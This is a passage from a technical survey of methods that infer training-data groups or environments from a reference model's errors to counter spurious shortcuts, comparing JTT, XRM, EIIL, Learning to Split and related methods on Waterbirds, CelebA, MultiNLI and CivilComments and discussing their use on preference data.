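The error set behind these gains is far from a clean split. *Just Train Twice* reports how much more frequent each group is in the Waterbirds error set than in the training data, which gives roughly this composition:

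| Group | Shortcut and label | Share of training set | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | agree | 73% | 1% |
| Waterbirds on water | agree | 22% | 53% |
| Landbirds on water | disagree | 4% | 27% |
| Waterbirds on land | disagree | 1% | 19% |

More than half of the errors are agreeing examples. According to the paper, the reference model tends to miss waterbirds on any background because they are the rarer class. Repeating these images still helps, since worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7 per cent without them. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group made little difference (86.0 per cent).

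Part of JTT's gain on Waterbirds therefore comes from giving the rarer class more weight. That part would not carry over to preference pairs, which have no rare class.

On text, the errors are less informative about the shortcut. The worst group makes up 1.0 per cent of the MultiNLI training set and only 2.2 per cent of the error set. On CivilComments, the shares are 0.9 and 7.8 per cent, but just balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels did about as well there as group DRO.

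### Correct-n-Contrast

*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) keeps the reference model biased by stopping training early or by applying strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It then treats the model's predictions as guesses about the shortcut. If the model predicts "landbird", for example, the background is probably land. These guesses were right for 94.7 per cent of images on Waterbirds and 84.0 per cent on CelebA.

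A second model learns from comparisons. For each image, called the anchor, the method selects "positives", which have the same label but a different prediction, and "negatives", which have a different label but the same prediction. If the anchor is a waterbird on water, a typical positive is a waterbird on land, and a typical negative is a landbird on water. Let $z$ be the model's representation of the anchor, and $z_m^+$ and $z_n^-$ those of the $M$ positives and $N$ negatives. The model minimizes

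$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{e^{z \cdot z_m^+/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{z \cdot z_j^+/\tau} + \sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{z \cdot z_n^-/\tau}}$$

together with ordinary cross-entropy, where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates near from distant representations. The loss falls as the two waterbirds move closer together and the two birds on water move apart. A representation of the background would do the opposite.

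Correct-n-Contrast reached 88.5 per cent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 88.8 on CelebA, close to group DRO on both. On CivilComments it reached 68.9 per cent, but average accuracy fell from 92.1 to 81.7.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much errors in the split reduce accuracy. On a version of Colored MNIST where 0.5 per cent of images were counterexamples, they started from the true colours and replaced a share of them at random. Replacing 1 per cent lowered worst-group accuracy from 80.6 to 76.5 per cent for Correct-n-Contrast and from 78.4 to 70.2 per cent for JTT. Replacing 25 per cent lowered it to 53.2 and 43.6 per cent respectively. Even replacing 1 per cent matters because it creates more false counterexamples than there are real ones.

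### Automatic feature reweighting

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, make no attempt to bias the reference model. Their method, AFR, trains it normally on 80 per cent of the data and looks for errors in the other 20 per cent. A network that has memorized the counterexamples in its training data still tends to fail on new ones. Each held-out example gets a weight

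$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, $\beta_{y_i}$ compensates for the size of the class, and $\gamma$ determines how strongly errors count. With $\gamma = 4.4$, an image with $\hat p = 0.05$ gets about 60 times the weight of one with $\hat p = 0.99$, before the correction for class size. At that setting, each of the four Waterbirds groups carried between 15 and 31 per cent of the total weight. AFR then retrains only the network's last layer on the weighted examples, which usually takes less than a minute.

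Worst-group accuracy was 90.4 per cent on Waterbirds, 82.0 on CelebA, 73.4 on MultiNLI and 68.7 on CivilComments. On CelebA, no value of $\gamma$ balanced the groups, although balanced weights would have raised worst-group accuracy to about 86 per cent. Qiu and colleagues then trained a neural network to optimize the weights using the reference model's predictions and the class labels, but the resulting weights didn't balance the groups either. The predictions on CelebA don't contain enough information to separate the groups, which shows a limit of splitting by a biased model's errors.

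### Cross-risk minimization

LfF, JTT, Correct-n-Contrast and AFR all have settings that their developers tuned on validation data with group labels. Pezeshki and colleagues designed cross-risk minimization (XRM) to avoid this. It splits the data in four steps.

**Twin models.** XRM assigns each training example at random to one of two networks, $f^a$ and $f^b$. Each twin trains only on its own half, with a loss that gives every class equal weight. The twin that did not train on an example then makes a held-out prediction for it, which it cannot get right by having memorized that example.

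**Label flipping.** After each update, XRM may replace an example's label with the class $y^{\text{out}}$ that the held-out twin considers most likely. If that twin gives $y^{\text{out}}$ the probability $p^{\text{out}}$ and there are $C$ classes, the probability of a flip is

$$P(\text{flip}) = \left(p^{\text{out}} - \frac{1}{C}\right)\frac{C}{C-1}$$

With two classes, this probability is $2p^{\text{out}} - 1$. A twin with $p^{\text{out}} = 0.5$ never flips a label, one with 0.75 does so half the time, and one with 0.95 does so 90 per cent of the time. If $y^{\text{out}}$ already matches the label, the label stays the same. Both twins start with equal probabilities for every class, so no labels flip at the beginning.

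The flipped labels become the targets for the next update. Confident mistakes early in training mostly come from the shortcut, so each twin's mistakes make the other rely on it more. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber". Without this effect, each twin would learn enough about birds to classify roughly half of the rarest group correctly, and the counterexamples would be spread over both environments.

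The developer runs XRM with ten combinations of settings, such as learning rate and weight decay, and keeps the run that ends with the most labels flipped from their original values, ignoring runs that misclassify an entire class. This selection requires no group labels. On Waterbirds, the share of flipped labels correlated strongly with the worst-group accuracy of the model later trained with group DRO on the split.

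**The cross-mistake rule.** An example goes into the second environment if either twin gets it wrong:

$$e(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \arg\max_j f^a(x)_j \neq y \ \text{ or } \ \arg\max_j f^b(x)_j \neq y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This rule uses the original label $y$. The paper's code listing overwrites the labels during training and then applies the rule to the overwritten ones, so anyone who adapts it should keep a copy of the originals. The rule also works on validation examples, so the developer can use inferred groups to tune the final model. On Waterbirds, two classes and two environments yield four groups, which group DRO can use directly. Running XRM takes about as much compute as one ordinary training run.

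#### Two images, step by step

For example, with illustrative probabilities, an image of a landbird on land might belong to twin $a$'s half. After some training, both twins associate land with landbirds, and twin $b$ gives "landbird" a probability of 0.95. The formula yields a flip probability of 0.90, but the label stays the same because it already matches the predicted class. At the end, both twins classify the image correctly, and the rule puts it in environment 0.

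Twin $a$'s half also contains an image of a waterbird on land. Twin $b$ did not train on this image and gives "landbird" a probability of 0.90, so the label changes to "landbird" with probability 0.80. If it does not change, it can still change after the next update. Once it changes, twin $a$ trains on a waterbird labeled "landbird". This label matches the background but not the bird, so twin $a$ relies more on the background, and its predictions then flip more labels in twin $b$'s half. By the end, both twins classify the image as a landbird. This disagrees with its original label, so the rule puts the image in environment 1.

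Landbirds on water end up in environment 1 because of the opposite mistake. Many mislabelled images also end up there, because the twins predict a different label with high confidence.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested what the twins rely on by using images that join a handwritten digit to a picture of a coat or a dress. The digit matched the label in 99 per cent of training images, and the garment always did. When the digit was removed, the XRM model's outputs hardly varied between images, so it had learned almost nothing about the garment. Group DRO reached 86.7 per cent worst-group accuracy with XRM's groups and 85.3 per cent with the true groups, compared with 50.7 per cent for ordinary training.

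### The dependence on labelled validation data

Results for the older methods look much worse when the validation set has no group labels and the developer has to choose the settings another way. *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark study whose protocol Pezeshki and colleagues follow, uses worst-class accuracy instead. The table shows worst-group accuracies in per cent. The figures with group labels come from *Just Train Twice*, and those without come from Pezeshki and colleagues.

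| Method | Group labels in validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | yes | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| LfF | no | 75.0 | 53.0 | 57.3 | 42.2 |
| JTT | yes | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| JTT | no | 71.2 | 48.3 | 65.1 | 51.0 |
| Ordinary training | no | 66.4 | 54.3 | 67.9 | 67.2 |

Without group labels, JTT fell from 86.7 to 71.2 per cent on Waterbirds and from 81.1 to 48.3 on CelebA. It did worse than ordinary training on every dataset except Waterbirds. Tuning for average accuracy is worse still. *Just Train Twice* reports that this gives 62.5 per cent on Waterbirds and 40.6 on CelebA. A model with a high average has usually trained for longer with weaker penalties, and so has memorized more of the counterexamples.

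Pezeshki and colleagues argue that needing these labels defeats the purpose of searching for environments. Anyone who has them could use them to retrain the model's last layer directly.

However, tuning needs far fewer labels than retraining. JTT still reached 86.9 per cent on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images. AFR achieved nearly its full gain there with five, whereas retraining the last layer on the same five images did worse than ordinary training. So a few labels can be enough, but only for a shortcut that somebody already suspects.

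### XRM on images and on text

XRM needs no group labels in either the training or the validation set. Pezeshki and colleagues ran group DRO with class labels alone, with human-made groups and with XRM's groups, and measured worst-group accuracy on the human-made groups each time:

| Dataset | Class labels only | Human-made groups | XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (images) | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
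| CelebA (images) | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| MultiNLI (text) | 68.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments (text) | 66.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |

The average over the four datasets was 80.4 per cent with XRM's groups and 80.5 with human-made ones (the paper's text gives 80.6). In the same comparison, JTT averaged 58.9 without labels. BAM, which amplifies the reference model's bias by giving every training example an extra adjustable variable, had an average similar to XRM's, at 79.8.

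The average combines large gains on images with much smaller gains on text. XRM added about 21 points on each image dataset but only 3.5 on MultiNLI and 5.6 on CivilComments. Human-made groups did not add much more than XRM on text, so most of the difference comes from the datasets rather than from XRM.

Even the smaller gains may have little to do with the split. Ordinary training reached 72.0 per cent on MultiNLI and 74.0 per cent on CivilComments when human group labels were used only to select the best run. On these two datasets, choosing the right settings helped about as much as training on XRM's groups.

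However, average accuracy on MultiNLI was lower with XRM and group DRO (75.8 per cent) than with ordinary training (82.1). On CivilComments, the outcome depended heavily on how the groups were used after the split. Group DRO worked, but discarding examples until XRM's groups were equal in size lowered worst-group accuracy to 44.6 per cent, from 65.4 when only the classes were made equal.

The text results are probably weaker because the shortcuts explain fewer of the errors. In CivilComments, mentions of identity groups are only weakly related to toxicity. Many of a model's errors therefore occur because comments are sarcastic or borderline, and these errors don't help identify the shortcut. Preference data are probably more like CivilComments than Waterbirds in this respect, since many pairs are close calls.

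XRM's environments don't have to match human categories to be useful. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, Pezeshki and colleagues trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, using CORAL, a method that makes features similar across environments. Accuracy on the hardest style was 77.7 per cent with the true styles as environments, 77.3 with XRM's, 71.6 with random ones and 72.6 with ordinary training. In one of these runs, XRM's split partly followed the styles for pictures of houses but put every dog in the same environment.

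### When the intended feature is the easier one

The impossibility theorem applies to every method of this kind, and Pezeshki and colleagues show where XRM fails. They built two training sets from coloured digits. In set A, colour predicts the label better than shape does, and in set B the reverse is true. Each set has two versions with the same pooled training data. The versions differ only in which feature is intended and so keeps its relation to the label in the test data.

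| Training set | Intended feature | Ordinary training | XRM with group DRO | Intended feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shape correct 0.75, colour 0.85 | shape | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| A: shape correct 0.75, colour 0.85 | colour | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| B: shape correct 0.85, colour 0.75 | shape | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| B: shape correct 0.85, colour 0.75 | colour | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

XRM wins when shape, the harder feature, is the intended one (0.71 and 0.82) and loses when colour is (0.57 and 0.40). This holds regardless of which feature predicts the label better. In set B, colour is the weaker predictor, but XRM still treats it as the shortcut because the twin networks learn it faster.

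### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent work still uses the errors of a reference model, but it also shows how fragile the older results were. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, compared 24 methods on images, text and medical records. In one setting, nobody had group labels and the settings were chosen by worst-class accuracy. On text, where the model was BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, worst-group accuracies in per cent included:

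| Method | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| JTT | 65.1 | 51.0 |
| SELF | 20.9 | 36.9 |
| EVaLS | 40.6 | 38.9 |
| Evidential Alignment | 65.6 | 48.4 |
| Retraining the classifier with balanced classes | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| MARLA | 69.7 | 71.6 |

JTT and three newer methods (SELF, EVaLS and Evidential Alignment) all did worse than ordinary training on both datasets. Yet *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reported that Evidential Alignment consistently beat JTT and AFR without using any group labels. Published rankings in this field evidently depend a lot on who runs the comparison and how they choose the settings.

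Gourabathina and colleagues' own method, MARLA, builds on AFR. Like AFR, it gives more weight to held-out examples when the reference model assigns a low probability to their correct label. It then finds the few directions in the model's representation along which these examples vary most, and corrects the model's output only along those directions. The restriction protects the rest of what the model has learned. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.1 to 82.0 per cent when the correction could use all directions.

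Like XRM, MARLA helps more on images than on text. It gained 21 points over ordinary training on Waterbirds and 25 on CelebA, but only 8 on CivilComments and 3 on MultiNLI. Gourabathina and colleagues did not test XRM. XRM's published worst-group accuracies are higher than MARLA's on three of the four datasets, while MARLA's average accuracy is higher on all four. This comparison is rough because the experiments were set up differently.

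Their second setting is closer to that of a developer who knows about some shortcuts but not others. On CivilComments, they tuned each method on groups defined by a single identity, such as comments that mention Black people, and then measured worst-group accuracy over all identities. AFR reached about 38 per cent, with large variation between runs, compared with 48 for ordinary training, about 58 for JTT and between 65 and 67 for MARLA. AFR had reached 68.7 with labels for every identity. Tuning a method to fix one known shortcut can evidently make a model perform worse on the others.

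Splitting by errors is also harder with better pretrained models, because they make fewer mistakes. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, left JTT out of its CivilComments comparison because BERT's error rate after ordinary training was only about 3 per cent, too low for JTT's reweighting to work. Using held-out errors, as AFR and XRM do, partly helps, since a model that fits its training data almost perfectly can still fail on new examples.

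But a stronger model may also rely less on the shortcut even without debiasing. *UNMASK* tested this with HANS, a set of sentence pairs that a model gets wrong if it uses shared words to judge whether one sentence implies the other. RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, scored 74.5 per cent after ordinary training, and a debiasing method that used the discovered shortcuts added only about 4 points.

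## Searching for the partition that breaks a model's predictions

An algorithm can also search for the split that most disrupts a model's predictions, rather than applying a fixed rule to a reference model's mistakes. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning), the best-known method of this kind, looks for environments in which the same output of the reference model goes with different label frequencies.

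### EIIL's two stages

Creager and colleagues start with an ordinarily trained reference model $\tilde\Phi$ and keep it fixed. Each training example $i$ has a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. With two environments, that is one adjustable number per example. The probabilities define a soft version of each environment's loss:

$$\tilde R^e(\tilde\Phi, q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell(\tilde\Phi(x_i), y_i)$$

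The first stage chooses the probabilities that make the gradient penalty from IRM as large as possible:

$$q^* = \arg\max_q \sum_e \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, \tilde R^e(w \cdot \tilde\Phi,\, q) \right\|^2$$

IRM takes the environments as given and changes the model to make this penalty small, whereas the first stage of EIIL holds the model fixed and changes the environments to make the penalty large. The second stage samples one environment for each example from $q^*$, then trains a new model from scratch with IRM or group DRO.

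The penalty is largest when one environment has all the examples the reference model predicts correctly and the other has all those it gets wrong. To see why, let $u$ be the reference model's output for an example, expressed as log odds, and let the label $y$ be 0 or 1. The derivative of that example's loss with respect to $w$ is $(\sigma(u) - y)\,u$. It is negative if the prediction is right, because more confidence would lower the loss, and positive if the prediction is wrong. At $u = 2$, or 88 per cent confidence, it is −0.24 for a right prediction and 1.76 for a wrong one. When an environment contains both right and wrong predictions, their derivatives partly cancel, which reduces the penalty.

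For a Colored MNIST model that reads only the colour and is always 85 per cent confident, for example, the derivatives cancel exactly over the pooled data. In the original environments, where colour is right 80 and 90 per cent of the time, they add up to 0.04 and −0.04 respectively. Splitting the data into right and wrong predictions gives −0.22 and 0.22, which are about five times as large.

### Why the reference model's feature gets discarded

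Creager and colleagues' Proposition 1 makes the same point about the invariance condition itself. Suppose a shortcut $s$ has two values, matching the two labels, and the data is split into examples where $s = y$ and examples where $s \neq y$. On this split, a model that uses only $s$ violates the condition as badly as any model can, and no other split makes that model violate it more.

The proof measures the violation as

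$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid s, e_1] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid s, e_2]\,\Big|$$

When $s = 1$, every label in the "right" environment is 1 and every label in the "wrong" environment is 0, so the difference is 1. When $s = 0$, the labels are reversed and the difference is still 1. Since labels lie between 0 and 1, no split can give a larger difference. The original Colored MNIST environments give a difference of only 0.1 for a colour-based model. The larger difference may explain why EIIL reached 68.4 per cent test accuracy on this dataset, while IRM with the original environment labels reached 65.5 per cent.

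The proof doesn't require $s$ to be a feature that the trainers want to remove. If the reference model used only the intended feature, the split would separate the examples where that feature predicts the label from those where it doesn't, and the second stage would train a model to ignore that feature. This is why EIIL failed on Colored MNIST when few labels were wrong. The reference model had learned shape, which was the intended feature. The same explanation fits EIIL's poor result in Lin and colleagues' test with colour as the intended feature.

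Creager and colleagues confirmed that EIIL's performance depends heavily on the reference model by replacing that model with a hand-coded colour detector. EIIL then did well at every level of label noise, including the low levels at which it had failed with a learned reference model.

### Sorting by label within confidence bins

A simple alternative to gradient search is to group examples with nearly the same reference output into bins, then split each bin by label. Suppose a bin has 100 images that the reference model classifies as landbirds with about 95 per cent confidence, and 95 of them are landbirds. Putting the 95 landbirds in one environment and the 5 waterbirds in the other violates the invariance condition as much as possible, because the same output then corresponds to a 100 per cent chance of a landbird in one environment and a 0 per cent chance in the other.

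The violation is a squared difference in each bin, so swapping which class goes to which environment within a bin does not change it. Several partitions therefore score equally well, and some are useless. If landbirds go to the first environment in every bin, the environments are just the two classes and carry no information about backgrounds. If instead the class the model predicts always goes to the first environment, the partition separates right predictions from wrong ones.

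That second solution is the split JTT uses, and in practice EIIL often finds it too. On Colored MNIST, the reference model was so confident that only two bins contained images. Binning therefore amounted to splitting by errors, and it reached 69.0 per cent, about the same as the gradient search. On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues split by errors directly because the gradient search was slower and no better. EIIL then differs from JTT mainly in how it uses the split, since JTT repeats the misclassified examples a fixed number of times while EIIL applies IRM or group DRO.

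### EIIL's results

Results on Adult-Confounded, a dataset that Creager and colleagues made from census records, show how much the split contributes. The task is to predict income, which correlates with race and sex in the training data, but the correlations are reversed in the test data. Ordinary training reached 31.1 per cent test accuracy, and IRM reached 17.6 per cent with random environments and 79.8 per cent with EIIL's. Training on EIIL's environments without the invariance penalty still reached 69.2 per cent, because weighting the two environments equally gives each example in the smaller one more influence.

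On Waterbirds, EIIL with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3 to 78.7 per cent, compared with 84.6 per cent for group DRO with the true groups. The reference model was trained for only one epoch, and training it longer made the result worse.

EIIL raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 61.6 to 67.0 per cent. However, the reference model that did best in tuning was a constant classifier, which gives every comment the same label. Its errors were all the comments of the other class, so EIIL reduced to group DRO with class labels as the groups. The gain is therefore not evidence that EIIL can find a shortcut in text.

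These results also relied on validation data with group labels. Bao and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, tested EIIL without those labels. EIIL's worst-group accuracy was 64.5 per cent on Waterbirds and 41.7 per cent on CelebA, almost the same as with ordinary training (64.8 and 41.1).

### Repeating the search

A reference model that is not biased enough can be made more biased in stages. In *Repeated Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Mishra and Liu (2022) run EIIL's first stage, train a new reference model on only the larger environment, use that model to split the whole dataset again, and repeat. The larger environment should contain mostly examples where the shortcut agrees with the label, so each new model should rely more on the shortcut. They conjecture that this works when the shortcut predicts the label better than the intended feature.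 Gains levelled off after about nine rounds.

One test used handwritten digits placed on photographs, with each digit usually paired with the same background. When about 1.5 per cent of the images had a different background, repetition clearly improved on EIIL, and each round moved more of these images into the smaller environment. When about 15 per cent had a different background, ordinary training did best. The first reference model had already learned a good deal about the digits, which made it a poor starting point that repetition could not correct. On Colored MNIST, the gain from repetition was small because the first model already relied on colour.

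### Searching and training at the same time

EIIL finishes its search before the final model starts training, so the search can't use what that model learns about the intended feature. Creager and colleagues tried alternating between the two stages and saw no benefit, but other methods depend on alternating.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, introduced HRM, which assumes that each environment has its own rule for predicting the label from the shortcut features. It fits a mixture of $K$ such rules by minimizing

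$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j\, h_j(\psi_i, y_i)$$

where $\psi_i$ stands for the features that currently look like shortcuts, $h_j$ is the likelihood of the label under rule $j$, and $p_j$ is the share of the data that follows that rule. At first $\psi_i$ includes all features. After the examples have been clustered in this way, a second module selects the features whose relation to the label is stable across clusters. The remaining features become the new $\psi_i$, and the cycle repeats.

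In one synthetic regression test, 95 per cent of the training data came from one environment. HRM's highest error over ten test environments was 0.465, compared with 0.577 for HRM after a single cycle, 0.608 for ordinary training and 0.613 for EIIL. In a second test, EIIL fitted the training data best, but its error in the hardest test environment was 1.884, compared with 0.689 for ordinary training and 0.320 for HRM.

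However, HRM needs data whose columns are already meaningful features, such as a house's age and size, rather than raw pixels or words. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) extends it to neural networks by using neural tangent features, which describe how a network's output responds to small changes in its weights. This takes a lot of computation because the number of these features grows with the number of weights.

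Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, keep the idea of one rule per environment but make it cheaper. Their method, EDNIL, uses a network with a shared encoder $\Psi$ and several output heads $f^e$, one for each environment. An example most likely belongs to the environment whose head predicts its label best:

$$P(e \mid x, y) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\ell(f^e(\Psi(x)), y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{e'} \exp\!\big(-\ell(f^{e'}(\Psi(x)), y)/\tau\big)}$$

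Here $\tau$ controls how sharp the assignment is. Three losses train this network. The first makes the heads specialize, so that each example suits only one head. The second keeps the environments independent of the label. The third discourages splits where a separate model, trained with IRM on the current environments, has a different loss in each environment. Training alternates between the network and the IRM model.

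The second loss prevents a useless split in which each environment is just one class. Without this loss, accuracy on the hardest test set of a version of Adult-Confounded fell from 77.5 to 41.3 per cent, about the level of ordinary training. Without the third loss, accuracy was 72.5 per cent.

Huang and colleagues chose settings on data that resembled the training set, without group labels. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the hardest test set or group:

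| Dataset | Ordinary training | EIIL | EDNIL | IRM with a near-ideal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 21.7 | 63.1 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| Adult-Confounded | 40.7 | 70.2 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| Waterbirds | 72.8 | 68.6 | 78.6 | 83.2 |
| SNLI (text) | 52.6 | 51.7 | 54.5 | 56.9 |

In SNLI, a model must classify how two sentences are related, and the shortcut is that the second sentence alone often reveals the answer. EDNIL gained only 2 points on SNLI, but even the near-ideal split gained only 4, so a better search could not have helped much. The Waterbirds result is a little inflated because Huang and colleagues merged the training images with the validation images, which pair birds and backgrounds evenly. Merging them raised the share of counterexamples from 5 to about 14 per cent.

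### Learning to split

Bao and Barzilay define a revealing split differently, as one where a model trained on one part of the data fails on the other. Their method starts with a random split and repeats three steps:

1. A network called the Predictor trains from scratch on the training part, with a third of it held out to decide when to stop.
2. The Predictor labels every example in the testing part.
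3. A second network, the Splitter, learns to move the examples that the Predictor got right into the training part and to leave the rest.

The Splitter sees each example's input and label and outputs the probability $P_S(z_i = 1 \mid x_i, y_i)$ that it belongs in the training part. Its main loss compares this probability with whether the Predictor's answer $\hat y_i$ was correct:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}^{\text{test}}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{D}^{\text{test}}} \text{CE}\big(P_S(z_i \mid x_i, y_i),\ \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]\big)$$

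A split can also make a model fail simply by leaving it too little training data or examples of only one class. Two penalties rule out these trivial splits. One keeps about 75 per cent of the examples in the training part, and the other keeps the mix of labels similar in both parts.

On MultiNLI, a BERT model scored 79.4 per cent across a random split but only 27.8 per cent across the learned one. Sentences with negation words were mostly contradictions in the training part of the learned split and mostly not in the testing part. The method had therefore found a known shortcut, predicting contradiction from negation words, without having it specified in advance.

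Group DRO on the learned splits reached worst-group accuracies of 86.1 per cent on Waterbirds, 83.3 on CelebA and 72.1 on MultiNLI, with no group labels for training or validation. The Waterbirds search included the validation images, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

The method needs a lot of computation because it retrains the Predictor in each round, for up to 50 rounds. According to Pezeshki and colleagues, one run on Waterbirds took 20 hours, while XRM took 10 minutes on the same type of graphics card. XRM's splits also led to equal or better worst-group accuracy on all three datasets.

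Wrong labels are also a problem, because the Splitter can create a large gap by putting clean examples in one part and mislabelled ones in the other. Training for the worst part would then force a model to memorize the errors. Bao and Barzilay suggest that the method can be used to detect label noise.

They also tested a much simpler method for developers who do have group labels in the validation set. It trains a model on those labels to recognize the shortcut, applies the model to the training set, and runs group DRO on the resulting groups. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2 per cent on Waterbirds, 88.9 on CelebA and 77.7 on MultiNLI, higher than EIIL, LfF or JTT achieved with the same labels. Searching for a partition is therefore worthwhile mainly when nobody has labelled the shortcut.

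### Learning transformations instead of a partition

Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, create environments by changing the examples instead of dividing them. Their method, UAED, learns a probability distribution $\Pi_\phi$ over transformations $\gamma$, such as how often to give a digit the colour that doesn't match its label. It trains the model and the distribution together:

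$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\gamma\sim\Pi_\phi}\big[R^{e(\gamma)}(\theta)\big] + \eta\,\mathcal{P}(\theta;\Pi_\phi) + \beta\,\text{KL}(\Pi_\phi\,\|\,\Pi_0)$$

Here $R^{e(\gamma)}$ is the loss on the transformed data, $\mathcal{P}$ is a robustness penalty such as IRM's, and the last term keeps the distribution close to a starting distribution $\Pi_0$.

On Colored MNIST, UAED with the IRM penalty reached 72.3 per cent accuracy in the hardest test environment, compared with 66.8 per cent for IRM with the usual environments. The learned distribution gave about 35 per cent of the digits the wrong colour. Colour then predicts the label only 65 per cent of the time, so the colour shortcut becomes less accurate than classifying by shape.

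This objective is minimised over both the model and the distribution, so it favours easy environments unless the last term counteracts this. EIIL's first stage instead favours environments in which the model fails. When Matymov and colleagues removed the last term from their objective, the share of wrongly coloured digits fell to 20 per cent and accuracy fell to 67.5 per cent.

The results on other datasets are mixed. On rotated digits, accuracy rose from 65.8 to 94.2 per cent, but UAED could rotate the training images to the test angles, whereas IRM was trained on only two angles. On Waterbirds with a smaller network, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 78.0 per cent both with and without the learned distribution.

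More importantly, somebody has to supply the transformations. Recolouring digits is an obvious choice only if you already suspect that the model relies on colour. The equivalent for preference data would be rewriting responses to be longer or more agreeable. This can help remove a suspected shortcut but not discover an unknown one.

### What would have to change for large language models

None of these experiments used a language model larger than BERT, which has about 110 million parameters. For models with billions of parameters, storing the assignments would not be the main difficulty. EIIL needs only the reference model's outputs and one probability per example, so a million preference pairs would need a million probabilities. On Waterbirds, training the reference model and searching for the split added 0.4 per cent to the 4.7 hours that group DRO took.

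But a separate probability for each example can fit noise, and it doesn't assign new examples to an environment. A network that predicts the environment from the example, like the Splitter or EDNIL's heads, can assign new examples and is more likely to put similar ones in the same environment. The network would probably have to be a capable language model to recognize a subtle shortcut such as flattery. Creager and colleagues left both predicting environments with a shared function and searching in small batches to future work.

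Retraining would take more compute. EIIL needs one reference model, repeated inference needs about nine more, and Learning to Split needs up to 50. Developers could run the search on a smaller model or retrain only a few layers, but a small model may rely on different shortcuts than the large one.

Using the penalty also requires choosing what $w$ multiplies. In a classifier, it multiplies the output for each class. For a preference pair, it could multiply the difference $d$ between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(wd)$, and its derivative at $w = 1$ is $-d\,\sigma(-d)$. This is negative when the model ranks the pair correctly and positive when it doesn't, so EIIL's search would again separate right answers from wrong ones. A developer could get the same split by checking which pairs the model ranks incorrectly. The choice is harder for demonstrations,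 because a model makes hundreds of word-by-word predictions for each response and no single one is the answer.

In the second stage, IRM's penalty is the square of an average over a whole environment, which is hard to estimate from small batches. If 1 per cent of the pairs are counterexamples, a random batch of 128 contains about one. Training would therefore have to sample the smaller environment more often, or use group DRO instead.

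Two environments may be too few. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of cats and dogs in which a model can use two shortcuts, the background and the photographer's signature. The background matches the animal equally often in both environments, but the signature's relation to the animal reverses, so an invariant learner will discard the signature and keep the background. Splitting each environment again by whether the background matches the animal would expose both shortcuts.

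Preference data could reward length, agreement and tidy formatting at once, and a single split into right and wrong rankings would mix their effects. EDNIL can use more than two environments, and it tolerated extra heads on Colored MNIST, but that dataset has only one shortcut. Bao and Barzilay leave the search for several different splits to future work.

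## Finding and naming the feature behind a split

The methods described so far return a list of training examples but do not identify what those examples have in common. In a preference dataset, the pairs that a reference model ranks wrongly might be ones where the shorter response won, the rater made a mistake, or the subject was difficult. A developer needs a description of the feature behind the split to tell these cases apart.

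### Clusters in a model's representations

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) looks for hidden groups in the representations of an ordinarily trained model. If the model does much worse on waterbirds on land than on waterbirds on water, it must represent the two kinds of image differently, so they should be at least partly separable. The paper's method, GEORGE, clusters the activations of the model's last hidden layer, one class at a time. It chooses the number of clusters automatically and then divides them further, because the rare examples that the model gets wrong often form small clusters. Group DRO then uses the clusters as groups.

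GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3 to 76.2 per cent on Waterbirds and from 40.3 to 53.7 per cent on CelebA, where training with the true groups gave 89.3 per cent. In every run, one of its clusters held at least 91 per cent of the waterbirds on land, but these could make up as little as 19 per cent of that cluster. Using embeddings from a large pretrained image network for the clustering raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 87.3 per cent, but did worse than the original method on the other datasets.

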